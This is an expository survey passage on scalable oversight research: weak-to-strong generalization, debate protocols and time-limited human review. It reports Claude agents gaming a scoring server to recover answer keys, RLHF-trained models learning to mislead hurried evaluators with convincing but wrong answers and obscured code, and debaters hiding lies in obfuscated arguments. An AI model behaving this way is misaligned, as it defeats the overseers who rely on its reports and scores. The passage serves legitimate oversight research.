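The second task was chess puzzles from the website Lichess, in which the model had to find the best next move given the moves of the game so far. The results were nearly the opposite of those on language tasks. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. It rose above 40% when the gap between supervisor and student was small, but for any given supervisor it fell as the student grew. Some strong students trained by much weaker supervisors did worse than the same models without fine-tuning.

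Because small gaps gave good results on chess, the researchers tried crossing a large gap in small steps. In this method, which they call bootstrapping, a small model labels puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labels new puzzles for a still larger one. The idea comes from an old proposal for supervising very capable systems, in which people would align a slightly superhuman model and use it to help align the next. Other researchers have since tried to calculate how far such chains of overseers could reach. With two intermediate models between the first supervisor and the final student, accuracy on the puzzles kept improving as students got larger, whereas it had levelled off with plain training. Bootstrapping helped only a little in early tests on language tasks, and not at all on the third task.

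The chess puzzle experiments also tested a different kind of weak supervision, in which the labels are all correct but cover only easy problems. Each puzzle has an Elo rating based on how well people do on it. Models trained only on low-rated puzzles improved on the average puzzle. But on puzzles rated above 2000, they did about as well as models without this training, or slightly worse.

The third task came from the training of ChatGPT, for which OpenAI had used people's choices between replies to train a reward model. The reward model predicts such choices, and its scores then guide the assistant's training. On this task, students recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the two models were fairly close in compute. This task is the most like the real use of human feedback, so Burns and colleagues doubt that present methods will work unchanged on superhuman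 models. The correct answer is whatever the human rater preferred, so even a perfect score would only mean that the student predicts people's judgements.

The researchers added an extra round of training, in which they first trained the student to continue the recorded conversations, without labels showing which replies people had preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, even when the ceiling model received the same training.

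The same compute gap thus led to quite different results on different tasks. Burns and colleagues list the contrast between language tasks and reward modelling as an open question. Part of the answer may be that the abilities needed for the language tasks were easy to elicit. The researchers tested seven of the datasets and found that, on many of them, the largest models did about as well with five worked examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning. If five examples are enough to draw out an ability, flawed labels may be enough too.

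### Copying the supervisor

Burns and colleagues identify two ways in which their experiment may make the problem look easier than it will be. They call the first imitation saliency. A future model trained on vast amounts of human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people would say. If people then train it on their own judgements, it could learn to predict those judgements, including the mistakes. GPT-4 had no comparable practice at predicting the answers of a small language model.

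With plain training, the students must have copied some of the supervisor's mistakes, because they agreed with it more often than it was right. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student often improved early in training and then got worse as it learned the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 points to PGR on language tasks over training to the end, but identifying that moment requires the correct answers.

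Larger students, however, copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones. This is encouraging, but it is a poor guide to how a model that knows its supervisors well would behave. To see what would happen if copying were easy, the researchers added the supervisor's answer to the end of every question. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The test is extreme, since real questions don't come with the supervisor's answer attached, but a model that can predict a person's answer has much the same information.

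Another set of experiments kept the supervisor's accuracy the same and changed only the kind of mistakes it made. The researchers used the numbers a model computes internally from science questions. In the first version, the supervisor used some of the numbers available to the student, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers and became very little more accurate than it. In the second, the researchers randomly reversed some of the correct labels. The student could not predict these errors, so they largely cancelled out, and the student became much more accurate than its labels.

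A supervisor's accuracy is therefore not enough to tell how useful its labels will be. This also matters for human supervisors. A student could average away the errors of a tired rater who sometimes clicks the wrong button, but if a rater always prefers the longer answer, the student can learn that preference as a rule. Burns and colleagues suggest having third-graders label data for a strong model, to find out whether human mistakes affect it in the same way as those of small models.

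### Knowledge the student has already seen

The second problem is pretraining leakage. GPT-4's training data almost certainly included questions much like those in the language datasets, together with good human answers, so the weak labels only had to elicit what the student had already learned from those examples. A superhuman model's best abilities would not appear in any human text. It might have learned them by trial and error, and they could be harder to elicit.

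To test this, the researchers turned to images. Their supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and their students were two models called DINO, which had learned from pictures without any labels. The DINO models could not have seen the correct categories beforehand. AlexNet labelled 40,000 pictures, and the researchers trained a simple classifier on top of each DINO model to match these labels. They then tested it on 10,000 others. The scores, as percentages of pictures classified correctly, were:

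| | AlexNet alone | Student taught by AlexNet | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller gap (DINO ResNet50) | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 57.8 |
| Larger gap (DINO ViT-B/8) | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 41.5 |

Both students outperformed AlexNet, so the effect doesn't require that the student has seen correct labels before. The second student improved more than the first (7.6 points versus 4.1), but its PGR is lower because its ceiling was so much higher.

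The experiment only partly addresses the worry, because it doesn't show that weak labels would draw out knowledge that no person has. People can easily sort photographs into categories, and the categories correspond to visible differences that a model could learn from the pictures alone.

### What the gap consists of

Several researchers have since tried to explain why a student trained to imitate a supervisor can outperform it. They describe the gap between student and supervisor as something other than a difference in compute.

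Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, link the student's gain to its failure to imitate. They study tasks in which a model predicts a number, and measure error as the average squared difference from the right one. After training, the student still disagrees with the supervisor's labels to some degree, which they call the misfit. Under certain conditions they prove that

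student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 10 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 6.

The geometric proof treats everything the student could learn as a region of space that contains the correct answer. The supervisor's version of the task lies outside the region because it contains mistakes the student cannot represent. A student trained to match the supervisor ends up at the point in the region nearest to it. If the region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside, the path from the supervisor to the student meets the path from the student to the correct answer at a right angle or wider. Pythagoras' theorem then implies that the squared distance from the supervisor to the correct answer is at least the sum of the squares of the other two distances.

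The argument assumes that the student can represent the correct answer and finds the closest match to the supervisor. Charikar and colleagues prove a version in which both assumptions hold only approximately. Their proof also requires the set of functions the student can learn to be convex, which is true if training adjusts only the last, linear layer of the network. Burns and colleagues got better results by adjusting the whole network, a case the proof doesn't cover.

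When the student can reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly, both the misfit and the gain are zero. Imitation saliency poses the same danger, because a model that can represent everything its human supervisors might say, including their errors, could match their labels perfectly.

For Charikar and colleagues, a strong model differs from a weak one in how well it represents the data. They compare the strong model to someone who already speaks several languages and so finds Italian easier to learn. Larger models usually have better representations, but in one of their experiments with little data, the simpler model had learned the better representation. They argue that it should count as the strong model, even though ranking by size or compute would make it the weak one.

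In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved that, for classification tasks, a student can improve on its supervisor by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. Training on the weak labels reduces this disagreement, so training too long can remove the room for improvement. They also proved that a student that closely imitates a supervisor whose confidence doesn't match its accuracy will inherit the mismatch. That would be a problem for an overseer who relies on the student's confidence to decide which answers to check.

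### Different knowledge, different mistakes

Burns and colleagues mostly treat the supervisor as a worse version of the student, but the two might also know different things. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a simple neural network on a task with an easy part that is specific to the task and a hard part that is common to many tasks. The student has learned the hard part in pretraining, whereas the supervisor cannot learn it at all. They show that the student can learn the easy part from the supervisor's labels while keeping its knowledge of the hard part.

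A customs officer who reads little French might sort French invoices for a new colleague, setting aside those for goods that need a permit and making mistakes where he misreads a description. If his colleague reads French well but doesn't know the rule, she can work it out from his sorting and apply it more accurately than he did. If human supervision of stronger models works like this, people will have to convey what they want and leave the difficult part of the task to the model.

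Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked for such differences in existing language models by comparing their mistakes. The difficulty is that accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Two unrelated models with 90% accuracy would both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%, so they would match on 82% by chance. An earlier measure, error consistency, subtracts this:

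similarity = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

If the two models actually match on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for the probability each model assigns to each answer. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and a higher score means their mistakes overlap more.

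They then repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 datasets. Students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors. Tasks on which two models differ may also have other things in common, but this correlation fits the idea that the supervisor contributes knowledge of its own. If so, the usual ceiling, a large model trained on correct answers, is too low, because that model may still lack knowledge that the small model has. A student that combined the knowledge of both could have a PGR above 1.

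Similarity also affected how models judged each other's work, since a judge is likely to miss a mistake it would make itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers to exam-style questions without an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. Across all nine judges, models that made mistakes similar to the judge's got higher marks, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

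Goel and colleagues also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. If this continues, one AI system will be less and less useful for catching another's errors, no matter how well it scores on tests.

People probably make different mistakes than language models do, which on this account would make them more useful supervisors than a small model related to the student. But human mistakes may also be easier for a model trained on human writing to predict and copy. The experiments with model supervisors don't show which effect is larger.

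### Improvement without a gap

Some of the improvement may not depend on the student being stronger in any sense. Moniri and Hassani also study ridge regression, a statistical method that penalises large coefficients to keep a model from fitting random noise in its data. If the supervisor's penalty was too light, its labels contain noise, and a student with a suitable penalty can smooth some of it out. If the supervisor's penalty was already heavy enough or too heavy, the student cannot improve on the supervisor this way.

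In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) removed even the difference in penalties. In their first model, supervisor and student have the same capacity and use the same training rule, with no penalty and no early stopping. The student learns only from the supervisor's predictions on *m* new examples, yet it can become more accurate than the supervisor if *m* is within a certain range. With too few examples, the student learns too little of the task, and with too many, it also reproduces the supervisor's noise. Within the range, the limited number of examples forces the student to simplify, and it can lose more noise than useful information.

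PGR makes little sense in this case. A ceiling model trained with the same rule and the same number of original labels as the supervisor would, on average, be no better than the supervisor, so there would be no gap to divide by. When Zeinalpour and Najafi gave the student more capacity than the supervisor, the number of examples still mattered in some conditions, while in others whether the student improved depended on its size.

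These proofs concern simple statistical models, but language models provide related evidence. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding more supervisor-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even when the student was much larger than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues had similarly predicted that, with unlimited data, plain training should lead to perfect imitation and a PGR of zero.

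A student may therefore outperform its supervisor by averaging out some of the supervisor's noise, rather than by drawing on superior knowledge. The high scores on language tasks probably reflect prior knowledge, since GPT-4 could do many of them with a few examples in the prompt. In other cases, researchers would need to compare the student with one no more capable than its supervisor to see how much improvement remains.

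### Claude agents search for better methods

In April 2026 Anthropic reported an attempt to automate the search for weak-to-strong methods, described in full in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem. They could propose ideas, train models and share their findings with one another. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion, both small by the standards of 2026. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer, as in OpenAI's reward-modelling experiment.

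Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. The nine agents reached 0.97 after five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000. One of the agents' methods, which had a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on each example and combines the supervisor's label with the student's own prediction.

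The agents did not have the answer key, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and receive a PGR score. These scores gave them information that people supervising a superhuman system would lack. In some cases, agents used the scores to recover the key by changing the answer to a single question and submitting again. If the score rose, the new answer was correct. Some agents trained many versions of a student that differed only by chance and kept the one with the best score.

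On other tasks, the agents found ways to do without the supervisor. When judging solutions to math problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and had the student choose it. To judge computer programs, agents ran them and checked whether they worked. The researchers had foreseen none of these tricks and disqualified the ones they detected. A student can evidently get a high PGR without learning anything from weak supervision, so the score means little unless somebody also checks how the student achieved it.

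Trying the methods on other tasks is a better test. The agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming after the researchers adjusted its settings but not its design. The second-best had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on programming. It relied on the student's own judgement, which was much poorer in that domain.

Wen and colleagues also tried the method that had reached a PGR of 0.78 on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, using Anthropic's own training systems. Accuracy rose by half a point, which could have been chance. Before training, the model only slightly preferred one reply over the other, which was not enough to correct many of the supervisor's labels. The researchers suspect they elicited this preference badly, because they asked the model to choose A or B without letting it reason first.

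## A judge who cannot see the evidence: debate experiments

In weak-to-strong experiments, the overseer labels examples without help. Debate is a proposal to help the overseer by having two strong models argue against each other. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes it as a zero-sum game. Two models see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. The overseer then acts as judge and decides which model gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the models for winning.

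In their example, Alice and Bob debate where to go on holiday, with Alice suggesting Alaska and Bob suggesting Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of the passport or the express service, but can assess each point once somebody raises it. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie, and if that is false, training would reward the better liar.

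AI systems in 2018 were too weak for a direct test of this, so Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see. In their words, they replaced "thinks better" with "knows more". Most later experiments did the same.

The first experiment in "AI safety via debate" used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier trained to recognise digits from six randomly chosen pixels, which it did with 59.4% accuracy. Two search programs could see the whole picture. One claimed the correct digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing three pixels each. The judge then chose between the two claims. The honest program won on 88.9% of the pictures, even though a picture counted as a loss if the judge accepted any of the nine wrong digits. When its opponent did not have to commit to a digit at the start, the honest program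 won on only 74.4%.

### Hiding a story from the judge

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, set up a similar gap with text. They took difficult questions from QuALITY, the reading dataset Bowman and colleagues had used, and let the debaters, but not the judge, read the story. The stories were science fiction, so general knowledge was of little use. In 91% of debates, the judge started out 45% to 55% confident in each answer.

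The 19 participants, 12 of whom were on New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. The same person could therefore be the expert in one session and the overseer in the next. Their ability was the same in both roles, but they had read the story only as the expert.

One debater argued for the correct answer and the other for a wrong one. On each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round.

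In the control condition, called consultancy, the judge questions a single expert who argues for an assigned answer. The answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believed the expert would score 50%. The researchers meant this setup to represent a worst case of training on human feedback, in which the model has learned only to sound truthful.

Judges chose correctly in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. If the two methods were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The researchers estimated that a perfect judge would score about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had doubtful answers. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and revealed only 3.5% of the story.

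Dishonest consultants misled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies the judge got wrong, the judge had failed to get the consultant to reveal the decisive passage, which an opponent who had read the story could have quoted.

When GPT-4 replaced people as debater and consultant, judges scored 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy, a difference too small to show that either worked better. GPT-4 was a poor debater. About 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. It was also a poor liar, which may be why judges did better when the GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%).

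### More persuasive debaters

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from model debaters. They had GPT-4 Turbo, a newer model, write 16 versions of each argument, and a scoring model that had not seen the story picked the most persuasive one. Debates lasted three rounds, and the software again marked genuine quotations. In the final test, 21 people made 953 judgements on 47 questions. The researchers also used language models as judges, and in some debates GPT-4 Turbo judged two copies of itself.

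The judges' accuracy, in per cent, was:

| | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, without the story | 48 | 60 |
| With a consultant | 54 | 78 |
| With a debate | 76 | 88 |
| Judge with the story | 92.5 | about 89 or higher |

The last figure for people is an estimate based on the original QuALITY readers. Khan and colleagues also calculated the PGR and found that debate closed about 60% of the gap between a model judge without the story and the same model with it, but this gap came from the missing story, not from a difference in ability.

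Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. The debate result is encouraging because experimenters can measure persuasiveness by counting wins, without an answer key. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) then trained models to win debates against copies of themselves, and judges who could not see the story became more accurate.

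The human judges could often tell when to trust their own decisions. In debates without questions from the judge, they were at least 75% confident in 65% of their decisions, and 94% of those decisions were correct. Michael and colleagues had found more overconfidence at the top of the confidence scale, where judges who were at least 95% confident were right in 88% of debates. Khan and colleagues attributed 67% of the human judges' mistakes in debates partly to the honest debater's poor choice of quotations. The story often contained a line that would have settled the question.

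### When the judge can see everything

In these experiments, the judge's only disadvantage was missing information. The Google DeepMind study *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared such judges with ones that could see everything but were less capable than the debaters.

They used 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, including QuALITY and a version of the GPQA science questions, only the debaters could see an accompanying text. For GPQA, this text was an expert's explanation of the answer. In the other six sets, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Five of these covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and the sixth used questions with images. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones. Each judge chose between two answers.

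The table shows whether a debate made each judge more accurate than answering alone without the hidden text:

| Judge | Text hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden (text questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | no improvement | less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | more accurate | more accurate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | more accurate | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same as debaters) | more accurate | less accurate |

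When the text was hidden, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but showing the judges the text helped all of them more. When nothing was hidden, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro were the best test of debate because they were less capable than the debaters but could probably follow their arguments. One improved slightly, with a p-value just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the other did not clearly improve. One such result from two judges is weak evidence that debate helps. On the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate made no significant difference.

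Khan and colleagues had seen the same pattern in earlier tests, where Claude 2 judged debates between GPT-4 models on MMLU exam questions and did no better than when it answered alone. A judge that can see the whole question can ignore the debate and use its own knowledge, but a judge without the story has to rely on the debaters.

Debate consistently beat consultancy, even when nothing was hidden. But Kenton and colleagues point out that consultancy is probably an easy baseline, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, whereas an ordinary assistant gives the answer it considers best. They therefore also examined cases where the consultant argued for the answer the same model would give on its own. That answer was correct on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of the image questions.

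Judges mostly agreed with such a consultant, whether it was right or wrong. When it faced an opponent, they were much better at noticing its errors but also rejected more of its correct answers. On hidden-text questions, judges were more accurate overall with the consultant than with a debate. A judge who always agreed with the consultant would have scored 88%, so an opponent that raised doubts about everything could easily cause more mistakes than it prevented. Debate would compare better if the model were wrong more often, or if its few errors were very harmful.

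These results come from 2024 models, and newer ones might argue or judge better. The debaters had not been trained to debate, and the judges had probably practiced answering questions much more than judging arguments. Prompting the judges to reason before deciding tended to either make them less accurate or have no clear effect. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weaker judges followed their own reasoning and ignored better reasoning from the debaters.

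### What could replace the quotations?

When the judge cannot see the text, much of the benefit of debate seems to come from verified quotations. Khan and colleagues tested their model judges with arguments alone, quotations alone, and both. Judges did worst with arguments alone and best with quotations alone, so adding arguments to the quotations helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. Without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which its answer was correct, and the judge could not tell. Kenton and colleagues doubt that people overseeing more capable systems will have a tool like quotation verification.

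Debaters' ability to reveal evidence can also constrain claims that nobody checks. In an informal game by Irving and colleagues, two people argued about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel. Alice could say that a certain pixel was green without revealing it. If she was lying, Bob could reveal the pixel and win, so his choice not to reveal it was evidence that she was telling the truth.

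The software confirms that a quotation is in the story, so the judge does not have to trust either debater. The judge can also understand the quotation without having read the rest. Other subjects have ways to verify evidence too. A program can check a formal proof or run a piece of code, and Khan and colleagues suggest simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics. It is harder to give the judge evidence they can understand. A proof checker can confirm every line of a proof, but a judge who cannot understand the theorem doesn't know whether it answers the question.

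One of the logic tests in Kenton and colleagues' study shows that a judge can have all the evidence and still be unable to use it. The judge saw a list of simple facts and rules, such as "Fae is a cat", and two chains of reasoning, one of which contained false steps. The researchers examined 12 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had misjudged. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own, even though the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw correctly. A simple program could have checked the steps, but it could also have answered the question without a debate.

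In Go, a judge can rely on the rules instead of quotations. Irving and colleagues note that after a strong program makes a move, a second copy can reply and the two can play to the end of the game, when a novice only has to count the score. Fuzzy tasks such as giving advice don't end in a score that a novice can count.

For arguments in words, they suggest that debaters narrow the dispute to a step small enough for the judge to check. Suppose two debaters disagree about an advanced proof, but both accept that object A is the "left adjoint" of object B, that B is unique, and that left adjoints are unique. The judge can then conclude that A is unique without knowing what a left adjoint is. This only works if the argument can be broken into such steps and the judge makes no mistake on the last one.

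### A gap measured in computation

The theory of debate defines the weaker judge by how much computation it can do. The number of steps a polynomial-time judge can take grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Many problems take far longer to solve directly, because each extra digit or symbol multiplies the work.

Irving and colleagues showed that such a judge could decide very hard questions by listening to a debate. Suppose, for example, that Alice says there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. The judge can test one number but not a million. Alice must also say how many of the primes lie in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total. Because the total is wrong, at least one of the counts is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, picks a wrong one. Alice then has to divide that half in the same way. After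 about 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

The number of rounds grows slowly. About 330 rounds would be enough for primes with up to 100 digits, although there are 10<sup>100</sup> numbers to consider. The general theorem covers every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the question, however long it takes. For each one, there is a polynomial-time judge who reaches the right answer if both debaters play optimally.

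The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computation. To catch Alice in the 100-digit case, Bob would have to know the true number of primes in each half, and no existing computer could count them. The theorem also assumes that the judge never makes an error. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) sets more realistic limits on the honest debater's computation. In its simplest protocol, Alice writes out all her reasoning, Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Each side can also question copies of the other that have not seen the rest of the debate, which makes it harder to keep a lie consistent. If a piece of reasoning takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs computation roughly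 proportional to *T* log *T*, little more than the reasoning itself, and still wins if the liar has unlimited computation. The judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however large *T* is.

They extend this to questions on which people disagree. In one example, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because of its methods. It must predict what share of human raters would agree that the study is flawed, say three quarters. If the other model objects, raters judge the study, and the first model wins if the share who agree is close enough to its prediction.

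The number of human judgements then grows with *K*<sup>2</sup>, where *K* measures how sensitive the final answer is to errors in the predictions. If every prediction is off by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer changes by at most *K* points. In the worst case, *K* grows in proportion to *T*, and the method saves no judgements. Even for *K* = 1, the constants in the published protocol imply about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. The result therefore shows how the number of judgements grows, but nobody could run the protocol with human raters.

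The theorems also assume that the models can predict human judgements accurately, and that people could have checked the whole argument if they had read all of it. The judge is therefore weaker only in having less time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when a very capable system reaches an answer for which there is no argument of manageable length that people could check. They also leave open whether their results hold for judges who answer some questions wrongly, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did in the logic debates.

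A second debater may not always be necessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols in which a single model proves its answer to a much weaker judge. It extends them to computations that rely on an outside source, which is the role human judgement plays in the debate theorems. The model has to answer the judge's checks in a prescribed form, whereas a consultant can say anything persuasive.

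### Lies that neither debater can find

Debate can also fail when the honest debater knows that an argument is wrong but cannot find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. A dishonest debater breaks a question into many smaller claims, only one of which is false, and neither side can tell which one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives an example from Barnes about prime numbers. Suppose Alice falsely claims that a 600-digit number is prime. She divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob can run a fast test that shows the number is not prime, so he knows that at least one of her claims is false. But the test does not reveal the factors, and finding them could take longer than the age of the universe. If Bob has to choose one claim to attack, he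 will probably choose a true one and lose.

In this case, the judge could avoid the problem by running the same fast test. The problem is worse when an expert model has good grounds for calling a plan unsafe but no short argument to show it, and its opponent defends the plan with a long argument that contains one hidden mistake.

The 2025 paper has Bob estimate the probability that each claim is true, so he no longer has to find the false one. If one of ten claims is false and nobody can tell which, he can give each a probability of 90%. Alice cannot tell them apart either, so she cannot show that any of these estimates is far off. The protocol relies on computational indistinguishability, meaning that no feasible calculation can separate the false claim from the true ones. This property made Alice's lie hard to refute, but here it also limits what she can gain from lying.

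Debates about short stories are unlikely to produce obfuscated arguments, which require questions where the honest debater knows the answer but cannot point to the evidence. A quotation tool doesn't help with such questions. The stories in Michael and colleagues' experiment were about 28,000 characters long on average, so an honest debater could search the whole text for a line that contradicted the opponent. The researchers also warn that there may be effective dishonest strategies their debaters did not discover.

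## Reviewers who run out of time: speed and volume as the gap

Most judges in the debate experiments could have answered correctly if they had seen the story. Other overseers have access to the story, code or data and lack only the time to go through it. They may even be better at the task than the model they supervise.

A deadline limits how much a reviewer can find in one piece of work, and the remedy is to extend the deadline, whereas volume limits how much of the work anyone looks at. Suppose a team has 50 hours a week for code review and receives 100 changes that each take half an hour to check properly. If an AI system raises the number of changes to 400, the team can skim each one for seven and a half minutes, or check 100 properly and let 300 through unread. Spending more time on one change now means spending less on another. Researchers have mostly studied deadlines in experiments,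 where a time limit is easy to impose, and volume in the records of companies and open-source projects.

### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes a model's mistakes harder for hurried people to catch. People judged the model's work from before and after this training without knowing which was which.

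One task used the QuALITY stories, which Bowman and colleagues had given people five minutes to search. The model chose one of two answers to a question and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes with the story to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved an exercise from the APPS collection. They could run the program and write their own tests. Readers without a time limit established the correct answers for the stories, and an average of 34 tests per exercise determined whether the programs were correct.

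The researchers trained the models with automated rewards, not the evaluators' judgements. For the stories, they used two reward models, one that imitated people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY stories and one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. In a pilot, people wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so using two easy tests was a fair imitation of how people checked the programs.

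| | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong judgements, before and after (%) | Wrong work approved, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from story judgements | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Stories, reward from general votes | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Approval rose in all three settings, but correctness barely changed. In the first setting, the evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time when choosing between two answers, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

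The evaluators kept trying after the model was trained. The readers still used their full three minutes, and the programmers' average time rose from 540 to 558 seconds. But the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a programmer wrote, whereas the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so the programmers had to rely on their tests. In one case, the trained model's program fooled the programmer even though it passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% and did not fool the programmer.

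### More capable, or only harder to judge?

The model had not become more capable, judging by the answer key. It was right about half the time on the stories, no better than guessing, and anyone with half an hour to read could have outperformed it. Training had improved its ability to win approval within three minutes. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for true correctness instead, it became more accurate, and its remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

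In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and questioned whether this was ordinary training. During training on the stories, the model was given only the first 482 tokens (words or parts of words) of texts that average about 5,000. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the shortened stories as lacking the information needed to answer. The reward model was given none of the story, so it could not reward answers for being correct. Since the model could seldom find the correct answers either, it could learn little except how to be persuasive.

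Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with general votes, using complete stories, a newer model, and a prompt to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. Wen's team told them that it had left out information deliberately, to represent overseers who cannot consult everything. Chandna and colleagues replied that the paper doesn't mention this.

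The critics reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They found a milder form of the problem in the programming task, where about a third of the exercises were cut off. The evaluators had the complete story and still approved most of the wrong answers, and the critics' objections don't change that result. The objections do make it doubtful that standard training often produces a model like this one. The models were also small even for 2024, with seven billion parameters each.

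### Giving reviewers a critic

A model can also help an overseer who is short of time by pointing out possible mistakes. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested this at OpenAI with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that they trained to critique code.

To create ground truth, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each bug. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the altered programs and could run the code and consult manuals. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT each caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. On programs with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred a model's critique to a person's in 63% of comparisons.

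The models also raised many more false alarms, including bugs that did not exist and trivial complaints. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and raised fewer false alarms, though still more than people working alone. They often deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own, so the team's advantage came mostly from people removing bad comments. Longer critiques catch more bugs but also contain more false ones, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training.

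The contractors spent a median of 50 minutes on each review, so the experiment did not really test the effect of a deadline. The researchers attributed the contractors' lower score mainly to shorter reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They also thought that some people could surely beat the models. Comparing the models with the contractors OpenAI actually used is the right way to judge OpenAI's own oversight in 2024, but it provides little evidence about expert programmers.

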